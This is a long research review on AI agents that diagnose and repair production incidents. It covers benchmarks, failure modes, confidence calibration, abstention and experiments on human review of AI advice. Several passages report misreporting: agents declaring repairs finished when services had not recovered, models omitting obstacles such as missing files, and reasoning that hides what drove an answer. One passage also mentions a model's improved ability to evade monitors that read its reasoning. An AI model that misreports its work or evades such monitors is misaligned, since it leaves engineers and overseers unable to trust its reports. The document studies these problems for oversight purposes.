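An agent that lists five links, including three of the four true ones, scores 6/9, or 0.67. That was the best average any agent reached on the cases it got right. Switching from Qwen to Sonnet within the same design raised accuracy by 10.8 points but this score only from 0.66 to 0.67. Higher accuracy is therefore a poor reason to trust the details of an agent's causal explanation.

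Failed investigations were longer. The Sonnet agent averaged 38.2 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 30.5 when it was right. Failed runs were also more likely to include queries that returned nothing, or to move away from the services the fault had affected. During an incident, an engineer can see the length and the empty queries but cannot know which services the fault affected.

Lu and colleagues then examined 154 wrong investigations by the design they had run on both models. The stronger model failed in different ways.

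| Failure | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 51.9% | 26.0% |
| Never checked the resources of a named component | 63.5% | 34.0% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 44.2% | 30.0% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 34.6% | 28.0% |
| Misread what telemetry says about the calling or called service | 61.5% | 86.0% |
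| Named a cause outside the set of permitted answers | 20.2% | 82.0% |

Qwen mostly left out checks, which a reviewer could catch with a checklist. Sonnet ran more of the checks but misread the results. In the shop, checkout's telemetry would show payment calls taking eight seconds. That time includes the network and any queue in front of the payment service, so it doesn't prove that the payment code is slow. A reviewer who only confirmed that the agent measured the calls would not notice if it wrongly blamed the payment code. This suggests that with stronger models, engineers should spend more of their time checking how the agent interpreted its results.

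In a follow-up on a second system, wrong runs showed an average of 3.29 kinds of failure, compared with 0.71 in correct runs. This is the best evidence that traces contain signs of a wrong answer. However, the researchers judged each run against a list of the evidence that the known fault should have left, which an on-call engineer doesn't have.

The researchers also built a prototype that gives the agent a profile of the available data, a self-audit before it starts and a soundness check before it answers. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. The prototype did not reduce misread telemetry, which occurred in 11.8% of runs without it and 13.6% with it.

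### Bad reasoning or missing data

When an agent is wrong, the engineer needs to know whether to reread the evidence or collect more. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (July 2026), Gopal and Krishnan tried to distinguish these situations. They ran an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 70 OpenRCA cases. A second agent received the correct answer and searched the data for a chain of evidence leading to it. They called the error a reasoning gap if the second agent found such a chain, and data ambiguity if it didn't.

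| Part of the answer | Correct | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Time of onset | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, 120 of the 130 errors were reasoning gaps. The count probably exaggerates the role of reasoning, since it is much easier to find a path to an answer you already know. The evidence may have fitted several other causes equally well, so Gopal and Krishnan treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum. Two site reliability engineers checked 30 of the labels and broadly agreed with them, but they had also seen the answers.

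In one case, the true cause was a shipping service that was reading huge amounts of data from disk. The agent noticed the large reads and listed the service as a candidate with the right start time. It then dismissed the service in one line because the trouble there had begun later than in the checkout service, which it blamed instead. In two of the three wrong cases that Gopal and Krishnan describe in detail, the agent had the correct component on its list and eliminated it for a poor reason. Engineers should therefore read why an agent rejected each alternative, even if the case for its chosen cause looks strong.

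This agent went wrong by following the researchers' instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly. On a second set of 78 cases, deleting that instruction raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 24.4%. Keeping it and adding written advice drawn from the errors in the first set raised the share to 35.9%. If an agent keeps failing in the same way, its team may gain more from correcting its instructions than from catching each error in review.

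### Stated reasoning and recorded tool calls

A language model generates its explanation as text, and factors the text never mentions can influence its answer. An engineer who reads a trace for errors may therefore be checking reasoning that did not lead to the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and, where a hint had changed the model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Similarly, if a colleague renamed an alert "database again?", an operations agent might lean towards the database because of the title, then justify the choice with graphs instead.

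The problem persists in newer models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the models' system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

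An agent might fail to report an obstacle, such as a memory profile it had no permission to open. It might tell the on-call engineer that the new release has an unbounded cache without adding that it never saw what was in memory. The engineer could easily find this gap if the evidence record keeps failed tool calls, because the denied request would be listed there.

Records of an agent's tool calls are more reliable than its explanations because ordinary software produces them. They show what the agent requested, what it received and what it never requested. Researchers increasingly score these records instead of the explanations. Lu and colleagues labelled 92,501 database queries by their content and results, not by the agent's account of them. Kwok and colleagues count an item as inspected only if the tools recorded it.

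Even with a log of calls, engineers can't tell whether a result affected the conclusion. They can test this by replaying the investigation with that result changed or withheld. If the agent still blames the payment release when the replay shows memory level on both versions, the memory graph wasn't the reason for its answer. Replaying takes too long during an outage but is practical for a team testing its agent on old incidents.

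| What the engineer checks | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | Contradictions, poor reasons for rejecting a hypothesis, claims broader than the evidence | Influences and obstacles that the agent doesn't mention |
| Recorded tool calls | Missing, failed or repeated queries, invented results | Why the agent drew its conclusion, misread results |
| A replay with altered evidence | Whether a result affects the answer | Faults in evidence that nobody thought to alter |

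### Repairs that agents call finished

An agent's claim to have fixed a fault needs as much checking as its diagnosis. Fu and colleagues gave agents 20 broken systems, built on three realistic applications, and one hour to repair each. Software then checked whether the service worked under continuing traffic and whether the repair was safe and would last, for instance through a restart. They ran 3,000 attempts with ten models, and the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

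Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of these passed. About half of the rest failed because the service hadn't recovered when the agent declared it fixed. Sometimes a queue was still draining, but more often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records. Most of the others failed a safety check, for example because the agent kept changing settings it had already fixed.

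On the tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the solution in 595 attempts. They declared the repair complete in 549 of them, but only 15 of the 595 passed. In the shop, an agent could roll back the payment release, see the alert clear and report success while customers who were charged twice during the retries are still waiting for refunds. The engineer should ask for the state of the queues and the payment records before closing the incident.

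For eight of the models, raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the pass rate from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per attempt rose 2.3 times.

### Scores in 2026

Accuracy figures for operations agents vary widely, mainly because the tests require different things. LLM Stats, a website that tracks benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9% on OpenRCA. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first with 47% in a Hugging Face ranking for ITBench-AA, in which agents identify faults from recorded evidence. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* reports that the best models identified root causes only 25% of the time across 1,079 test cases. Traversal, a vendor that helped build the test, has an interest in showing that general models are not enough.

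| Test | Date | Score | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 34.9% | Every requested field is correct |
| OpenRCA, GPT-5.2 with the test's own agent | July 2026 | 11.4–29.4%, depending on the system | Every requested field is correct, with the time within 60 seconds |
| OpenRCA 2.0, average of 11 models | June 2026 | 20.7% | The exact set of causes |
| ORCA-bench, best models | July 2026 | 25% | The correct root causes |
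| ITBench-AA, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 47% | The correct faults, from recorded evidence |
| Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.0% | One faulty service |
| DataTrace, average of seven models | November 2026 | 48% | The faulty object in a data pipeline |
| Incident-Arena, best configuration | Autumn 2026 | 64.3% | A safe repair that lasts |

To estimate how often an agent is right, an engineer first needs to know which of these definitions the vendor used. The 90.0% score for naming a service doesn't show how often an agent can identify the setting to change. Models also improve quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best average performance in Incident-Arena, already had a successor by November.

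### What injected faults leave out

Injected faults tend to be sudden and come from a fixed list. The 70 OpenRCA cases that Gopal and Krishnan audited cover 15 fault types, such as high processor load or lost network packets. The shop's leak would suit such a test poorly because it grows too slowly to show in half an hour of telemetry.

The tests also give the agent information that nobody has during a live incident. OpenRCA supplies the half-hour in which the fault occurred and the number of causes. Riddell and colleagues guaranteed that all the alerts came from a single fault. In production, an agent may have to decide whether anything is wrong, and few tests include cases where the right answer is to change nothing. ORCA-bench is an exception, with 195 such cases.

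Artificial fault schedules can distort test results in ways that look like poor reasoning. In the cases that Gopal and Krishnan audited, the median gap between faults was 26.6 minutes, shorter than the half-hour window. Many windows therefore began with lingering effects of the previous fault, which may be why preferring the earliest anomaly did so much harm. The same rule might be sensible on a live system where faults are weeks apart.

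The test systems are mostly public demonstration applications, which models may have seen in training. They lack the undocumented dependencies and half-finished migrations of an old production system, and nobody else is changing them while the agent works. These differences probably make live incidents harder than the tests, though a company's own runbooks and incident history could make some incidents easier.

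Lu and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing the true cause when they looked for flaws, as did the engineers who checked Gopal and Krishnan's labels. None of the studies measured whether an engineer who doesn't know the cause and has a few minutes to read a trace can tell a right conclusion from a wrong one.

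## Confidence scores tested on past incidents

An engineer with no time to read an investigation trace may look for a confidence score instead, such as "payment release: 80%". The score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 diagnoses marked 80% are right. The engineer could use it as *p* in the rule for when to check. Even with a calibrated score, about one in five diagnoses marked 80% should be wrong, so a single incident can't show whether the score is calibrated. Researchers test scores on many past incidents whose causes engineers have established.

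### Expected calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts diagnoses into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share that were right:

ECE = Σ (diagnoses in bin / all diagnoses) × |share right − average score|

Here is an invented example with 100 diagnoses.

| Bin | Diagnoses | Average score | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
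| Below 50% | 20 | 30% | 8 (40%) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 50–80% | 30 | 60% | 15 (50%) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 90% | 35 (70%) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15, so the scores are off by 15 percentage points on average. The agent is too cautious in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, which the ECE doesn't show. The errors in the top bin do the most harm. With the earlier figures for the payment incident, an engineer who believes the 90% score will skip the 5-minute check. At the true rate of 70%, skipping it loses 3.4 minutes on average.

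Confidence scores can also have a perfect ECE without helping engineers tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. The agent was right 58 times in 100, so marking every diagnosis 58% would give an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

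### PACE-LM, a first attempt for cloud incidents

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, was the first serious attempt to calibrate confidence in diagnoses of cloud incidents. At the time, GPT-4 identified the right cause in 43.4% of incidents, and its wrong answers sounded plausible. For example, when machines became unreachable after an upgrade, it gave outdated firmware as the cause, but the actual cause was a bug in how the operating system numbered groups of processors.

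The method treats the model that proposes the cause as a black box and works in four steps.

1. **Retrieve similar incidents.** Software finds the past incidents whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the current one, about 15 on average, along with their recorded causes.
2. **Judge whether the evidence suffices.** GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents contain enough information to work out the current cause. After each analysis it answers yes or no several times, and the share of yes answers is the evidence score.
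3. **Score the proposed cause.** GPT-4 analyses the proposed cause against the same incidents, then rates it for truth, support in the record and useful detail. The method averages the ratings.
4. **Map the scores to confidence.** An optimisation step combines the two scores and chooses the boundaries between confidence levels that give the lowest ECE on incidents with known causes.

The second step matters because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones when the past incidents offered little evidence.

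The researchers used 98,308 incidents for retrieval, 2,000 to fit the mapping and 3,000 for testing. They report a total of 121,308 incidents but don't account for the other 18,000. They tested three models that proposed causes, in five set-ups altogether, and compared the full method with reduced versions.

| Version | ECE for GPT-4's diagnoses | Range over the five set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.082 | 0.053–0.084 |
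| Without the fitted mapping | 0.118 | 0.112–0.176 |
| Without the evidence score | 0.157 | 0.156–0.219 |
| Without either | 0.261 | 0.261–0.459 |

Both parts clearly helped, but the comparison omits the simplest baseline, a constant score equal to each model's average accuracy. A check by human labellers partly fills this gap. They judged 86% of the GPT-4 diagnoses with confidence scores of 80% to 100% to be clearly or very similar to the recorded cause. That is about twice GPT-4's overall accuracy, although the researchers measured overall accuracy differently. To reduce human labelling, they used GPT-4 to classify diagnoses as correct or incorrect, with a cut-off tuned on human judgements. In one set-up, GPT-4 therefore proposed, scored and graded the causes, and its blind spots could have affected all three steps.

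PACE-LM is now mainly of historical interest because it runs no queries on the current incident. A high score shows that a cause fits past incidents. In Meta's Diviner, that fit could suggest a hypothesis but never support one. If the shop had three payment leaks last year, PACE-LM might give a high score to a diagnosis of a fourth leak on a night when the database was at fault.

### Confidence over a long investigation

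Today's agents take dozens of steps, and because those steps can depend on each other, multiplying the agent's confidence in each one doesn't give the chance that the whole investigation succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of reading the correct cluster, and two of its steps are both right if it is and both wrong if it isn't. Multiplication gives 25%, but the chance that both steps are right is 50%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured this effect in a simulation of household tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent completed all 20 without a mistake 62% of the time.

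Agents also estimated their overall chance of success after every step. On 300 questions that required looking things up, one model's estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, which only 15 runs reached. Its expected calibration error (ECE) across all steps was an unremarkable 0.125. A standard correction reduced that to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident throughout, and more so in later steps.

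In the household simulation, where runs could last 50 steps, the number of steps predicted success better than the agent's own confidence estimate did. For one small model, step count had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.53 for the agent's estimate. For another, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, and the agent was more confident in runs that failed. None of these tasks involved incidents, but Lu and colleagues found that failed fault investigations also ran longer than successful ones. Engineers should probably be wary of a confident conclusion at the end of an unusually long investigation.

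Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tried to correct such scores by using the whole run. They fitted a simple statistical model to 48 features of the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words, such as how these change from step to step. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this reduced ECE from 0.656 for the agents' stated confidence to 0.031. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so much of the gain probably came from lowering nearly all the scores. The method needs word probabilities, which some model providers don't disclose.

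Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at each step and rewarded it according to whether the whole run succeeded. On simulated household tasks, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the success rate did not drop.

### Agreement between separate analyses

Another approach is to run several investigations and check whether they find the same cause. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, did this for faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks because they considered models' own confidence values poorly calibrated. Up to five AI analysts worked in separate sessions with different methods, and a hypothesis ranked higher if several of them proposed it. Only one analyst saw the theory of the person who reported the fault, so it couldn't mislead the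 others.

On 12 past incidents, the system listed the faulty file among its top three hypotheses 10 times, compared with 8 for a single agent. Its median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Agreement among the analysts was a useful sign, but an explanation could be correct without it. In one case, only the analyst that had seen the reporter's theory found a fully correct explanation. The analysts also shared a summary of the evidence, so an error in that summary could have misled all of them and made their agreement weak evidence.

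Any calibration test needs someone to decide which diagnoses were right, and the study also showed that experts can disagree about this. Two experts compared the top three hypotheses with the known fix. The first accepted a hypothesis in 4 of the 12 cases and the second in 9. A system that gave 75% confidence in every case would therefore look perfectly calibrated by the second expert's judgments but badly overconfident by the first's.

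### Declining to name a cause

An agent can also abstain, or withhold a conclusion, when the evidence is inadequate. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which diagnoses faults in Azure's datacentre networks using fixed rules instead of a language model. The system it replaced added up weighted scores from different telemetry sources and named the device with the highest total as the cause. Because large networks always contain some minor faults, the old system always named a device, and it was wrong 18% to 22% of the time.

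Gaikwad and Pandey argue that a cut-off on the old score wouldn't have solved this, because a middling score can mean either that evidence is missing or that it conflicts. CoreSec's rules specify which sources it must have and which are decisive on their own. For instance, it won't identify a server's cable as the cause without a recent signal from that server's network card. When it abstains, it lists for the engineer the sources that had no fresh data and the devices that showed partial signs of trouble. Missing telemetry caused about 60% of abstentions, and conflicting evidence caused 39%.

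CoreSec has processed more than 700,000 incidents. Its abstention rate fell from 10% to 1.5% as engineers added telemetry sources, and its false positive rate is below 1%. The true false positive rate may be higher, because the engineers who recorded the true causes could see CoreSec's answer. Both rates matter when comparing systems. An agent that names a cause in 40 of 100 incidents and is right in 38 is 95% accurate on those 40, but leaves engineers to solve the other 60.

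*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes abstaining from two other ways of stopping. An agent escalates when an accountable person should make the decision, and clarifies when the request is ambiguous. In the shop, it would abstain if the memory data were missing, escalate if the rollback also removed a security patch, and clarify if "checkout" could mean the website or the app. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent which can't tell whether an action worked should name what it couldn't confirm, run one limited check, and hand over if it still can't tell. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of abstention, doesn't count an agent as abstaining if it acts first and mentions its concern later.

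### Labels in current products

Traversal's agent labels each diagnosis High, Medium or Low. According to Traversal's *Understanding results*, High means strong correlations and consistent evidence across several signals, and Medium means a likely theory with some data missing. The company says the label reflects "data completeness", not certainty. Like the label in ARGUS, it can't be used as *p*, because an agent can have complete data and misread it.

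During an incident, the vendor incident.io's agent shows "conviction", a rating of how well the evidence supports its current theory. The documentation page *measuring accuracy* explains that the company grades the diagnosis separately after the incident closes, by asking where an engineer who acted on it would have ended up.

| Grade | Result of acting on the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 0% | The engineer looks in the wrong part of the system |
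| 35% | The engineer looks in the right area but does work that wouldn't fix the fault |
| 65% | The engineer reaches the fix after finding one missing piece |
| 100% | The engineer goes straight to the fix |

These percentages are grades for usefulness, not probabilities. The company grades only incidents with a known cause, which probably excludes some of the hardest ones.

Neither vendor's guide reports how often diagnoses at each level of confidence turn out to be right. Other vendors may publish such figures, and a buyer should ask for them. A team can also calculate its own by saving each diagnosis with its confidence label and comparing the diagnosis with the cause established later. This would be possible with Google's agents, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues require them to log their hypotheses, reasons and confidence.

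### Rare incidents, new models and changed services

Like the overall average in the earlier example, a well-calibrated score can hide poor results on a rare type of incident. Suppose an agent gives 100 diagnoses a confidence score of 90% and gets 90 of them right. If it was right about 86 of 90 sudden failures but only 4 of 10 slow leaks, its accuracy on the leaks was 40%, far below its stated confidence. The team would struggle to estimate its true accuracy on leaks from so few cases, because 4 right out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

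Scores also go out of date. The mapping from raw scores to confidence describes how often one model was right on one set of services. If a team replaces the model with a better one, the old mapping will probably make its scores too low, and engineers will waste time on checks. If the team moves payments to a new database, the agent may get worse while its scores stay the same.

Re-fitting requires labelled cases. In a test by Lin and colleagues, 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three quarters of the time, and 200 almost always improved it. More labels didn't make the scores better at separating successes from failures. A team that establishes the cause of ten incidents a month would need two and a half months to collect 25 cases and 20 months to collect 200, and by then it would probably have changed models again.

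Replaying old incidents is faster. When incident.io changes its models or prompts, it replays past incidents and investigates each one several times to allow for chance. Replay works well for testing a new model, but less well after a service has changed, because the old incidents happened on an earlier version of the system.

### A percentage or a list of open checks

A percentage helps an engineer decide whether to check a diagnosis, but doesn't show what to check. Suppose two reports both give the payment release a 70% chance of being the cause. In the first, the comparison of traffic between versions timed out, and the engineer should rerun it because that takes only a minute. In the second, the only check left is a memory profile that takes an hour, so the engineer might do better to roll back two servers and watch them. Lin and colleagues make the same point about agents in general,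 noting that two runs can be equally likely to fail even though only one may still be easy to rescue.

Gaikwad and Pandey report that Azure's engineers prefer an abstention with context to a confident wrong answer, which takes them about twenty minutes to disprove. But a list of open checks omits tests that the agent never considered, and a long list doesn't show which test matters most. A percentage is more useful for sorting, for example when an engineer has 20 overnight reports and time to read five, although people don't always respond sensibly to the confidence they see.

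A report can include both, along with the past results the number is based on. The shop's report might read: "Payment release, 70%. With this model, 28 of 40 similar diagnoses were right, but only 3 of the 40 were slow leaks. Still open: requests per server by version (timed out, about 1 minute to rerun)."

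## Experiments on how people review AI advice and plans

Even an accurate confidence score helps little if an engineer accepts every diagnosis, or none. Experiments can measure these habits because the researchers know the right answers and control what each participant sees. Most of the experiments below paid members of the public to do short tasks unrelated to servers. They are good evidence that one display works better than another, but weaker evidence of how much difference the better display would make during an incident.

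### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

Three experiments that predate language-model agents shaped the debate. The AI systems they used are now outdated, but people have changed less since then.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether an AI's explanations help people notice its mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so following it blindly would have gained them little. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

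Seeing the AI's answers and confidence helped people on all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions), but adding explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. The averages hide how the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes easy to spot.

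The participants could read a whole review in seconds and learned immediately whether they had answered correctly. On-call engineers have far more data to read and may not learn the true cause for days, but they also get a recommendation with a plausible argument for it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before they accepted AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer and picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In the simplest designs, people immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. In three others, which the researchers call cognitive forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

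When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose its ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With forcing, people chose the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing restored less than half of the lost accuracy. Answering first is the best-known of the three forcing designs, but its results did not differ significantly from those of waiting or clicking.

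Forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. If forcing helped on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on the others fell from about 72% to 67%. Some people apparently rejected good advice because they had already settled on something else.

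Diagnosing a payment outage is harder than finding the rice on a plate, and a 30-second wait is more annoying when customers can't pay. Answering before seeing the AI's advice also works only if people have some chance of being right, and an engineer who has never worked on the payment service may have no useful first answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In five studies with 731 people in total, participants picked the correct exit from a maze out of four options, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its path. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

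Highlighting the AI's suggested path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the path, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. When the AI described the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version.

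This is the most encouraging of the three results for operations, because in a large maze, as in an incident, finding the answer takes much longer than checking it. But every wrong answer in the maze came with a visibly broken path, while a wrong diagnosis can come with an accurate graph, like the one of the payment database's median query time, and a link to that graph wouldn't expose the mistake.

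Later attempts to improve how people rely on AI advice have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Editing a plan and approving its steps

Operations agents also propose plans with several steps, and people may review a plan differently from a single answer. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an assistant built on GPT-3.5, now an old model, with 248 members of the public. The assistant carried out six simulated tasks, such as repaying a credit card or setting an alarm. About half of the participants could edit the assistant's plan before it started. Independently of this, about half approved or corrected each action, while the others let the assistant run.

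The plans for three of the errands had flaws, and few people noticed. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% said they distrusted a flawed one, depending on the group and the errand. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate.

Editing repaired some plans and damaged others:

| Errand | Problem | What people could do | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
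| Two currency trades | The plan put both trades in one step, so the assistant missed one | Edit the plan | 0% | 10–13% |
| Weekday alarms | None; the plan was correct | Edit the plan | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| A trip to Japan | The plan was correct, but the assistant often picked the wrong itinerary | Approve or correct each action | 3–6% | 22–23% |

Across all six errands, no group did significantly better than the others, and people who took part in both planning and execution reported a higher mental load.

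This task is similar in form to reviewing runbook steps. The trip to Japan is the most worrying case. People only had to compare the itinerary with their request to catch the error, yet more than three quarters of the trips still went wrong. The equivalent in the shop would be an approval request for the payment rollback that lists the wrong servers. On-call engineers would probably do better, because they know their systems and have more at stake than the five pence participants earned for each correct result. The damage to the alarm plan may apply more directly to runbooks, because an engineer who changes one step of a good runbook can easily break a later step that depends on it.

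### Learning how often an agent fails

Someone who works with an agent for months sees it fail and can adjust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people adjust after ten examples. The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

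Average bids for a chance to use the tool were 27 cents after it failed once in ten tries, 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. Participants were right to bid less after more failures, but the drop was small. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about those instructions could have lowered every bid. But doubts strong enough to reduce 45 cents to 27 should also have reduced 25 cents to 15, not 21. Participants probably distinguished too little between a tool that fails one time in ten and one that fails half the time.

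Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. People bid 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An operations agent that makes a silly mistake about a timestamp may therefore lose only slightly more trust than one that misses a subtle leak, although the two failures call for different precautions.

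Skilled people with more practice do better, but they react late. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with AI agents. In one part of each game, an agent could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Players could "mute" an agent to stop it from answering. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent immediately after the mistake.

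This choice resembles the decision to let an operations agent act alone. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, after an agent might already have lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions in a round of 20. The delay could be much longer in operations, because an engineer may wait weeks for the next comparable incident, while a quiz team gets feedback within seconds.

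### Experts and their own work

Engineers might be less prone than these participants to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against better evidence. They are experts doing their own job, so they can often judge the raw data for themselves, and they bear the consequences of a mistake. The larger bonus in the maze experiment suggests that stakes matter.

There is little direct evidence. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 evaluations of AI assistance with data analysis and decisions. They noted that even studies in which the AI always suggests one option and a person accepts or rejects it reach different conclusions about whether domain experts show automation bias. They also considered the lack of testing with intended users a main weakness of the field. Nearly all the studies that Raees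 and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The few studies of experts can't establish that they differ from laypeople, particularly when the two groups did different tasks.

The trivia tournaments provide more detailed data on experts, though not on experts doing their jobs. When the team answered together, the players gave their own answer first, then saw suggestions from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. By the researchers' count, the players missed only 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time. The final answers were better than those the players or the agents gave alone.

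The players' main weakness was sticking with a wrong first answer when one of the agents repeated it. In those cases, they failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this, which the researchers attribute to the teams' overconfidence in their first judgement. Similarly, during an incident, an engineer who suspects the payment database might stop looking after seeing it among the agent's hypotheses. When players and agents disagreed, choosing by the agents' confidence scores was barely better than guessing.

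Two other results suggest that experience does not guarantee skill in judging AI work. In the errands experiment, people with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the assistant more but were slightly worse at telling correct results from wrong ones. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional software developers, reports that AI-assisted development is a learnable skill that senior developers do not reliably have. It also links incomplete checking to a weaker understanding of the code. Neither study varied expertise experimentally.

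Knowing a service probably helps an engineer review the agent's work, because it gives them an independent way to test the agent's explanation. That advantage doesn't carry over to services they don't know, so a senior engineer covering an unfamiliar system for a night may be closer to the participants with the meal photographs than to the trivia champions.

### Losing practice at debugging

Reviewers need to know what a fault looks like, and they learn this largely by finding faults. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help interferes with that learning. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

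Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which is a plausible explanation for the larger gap.

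How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
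| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
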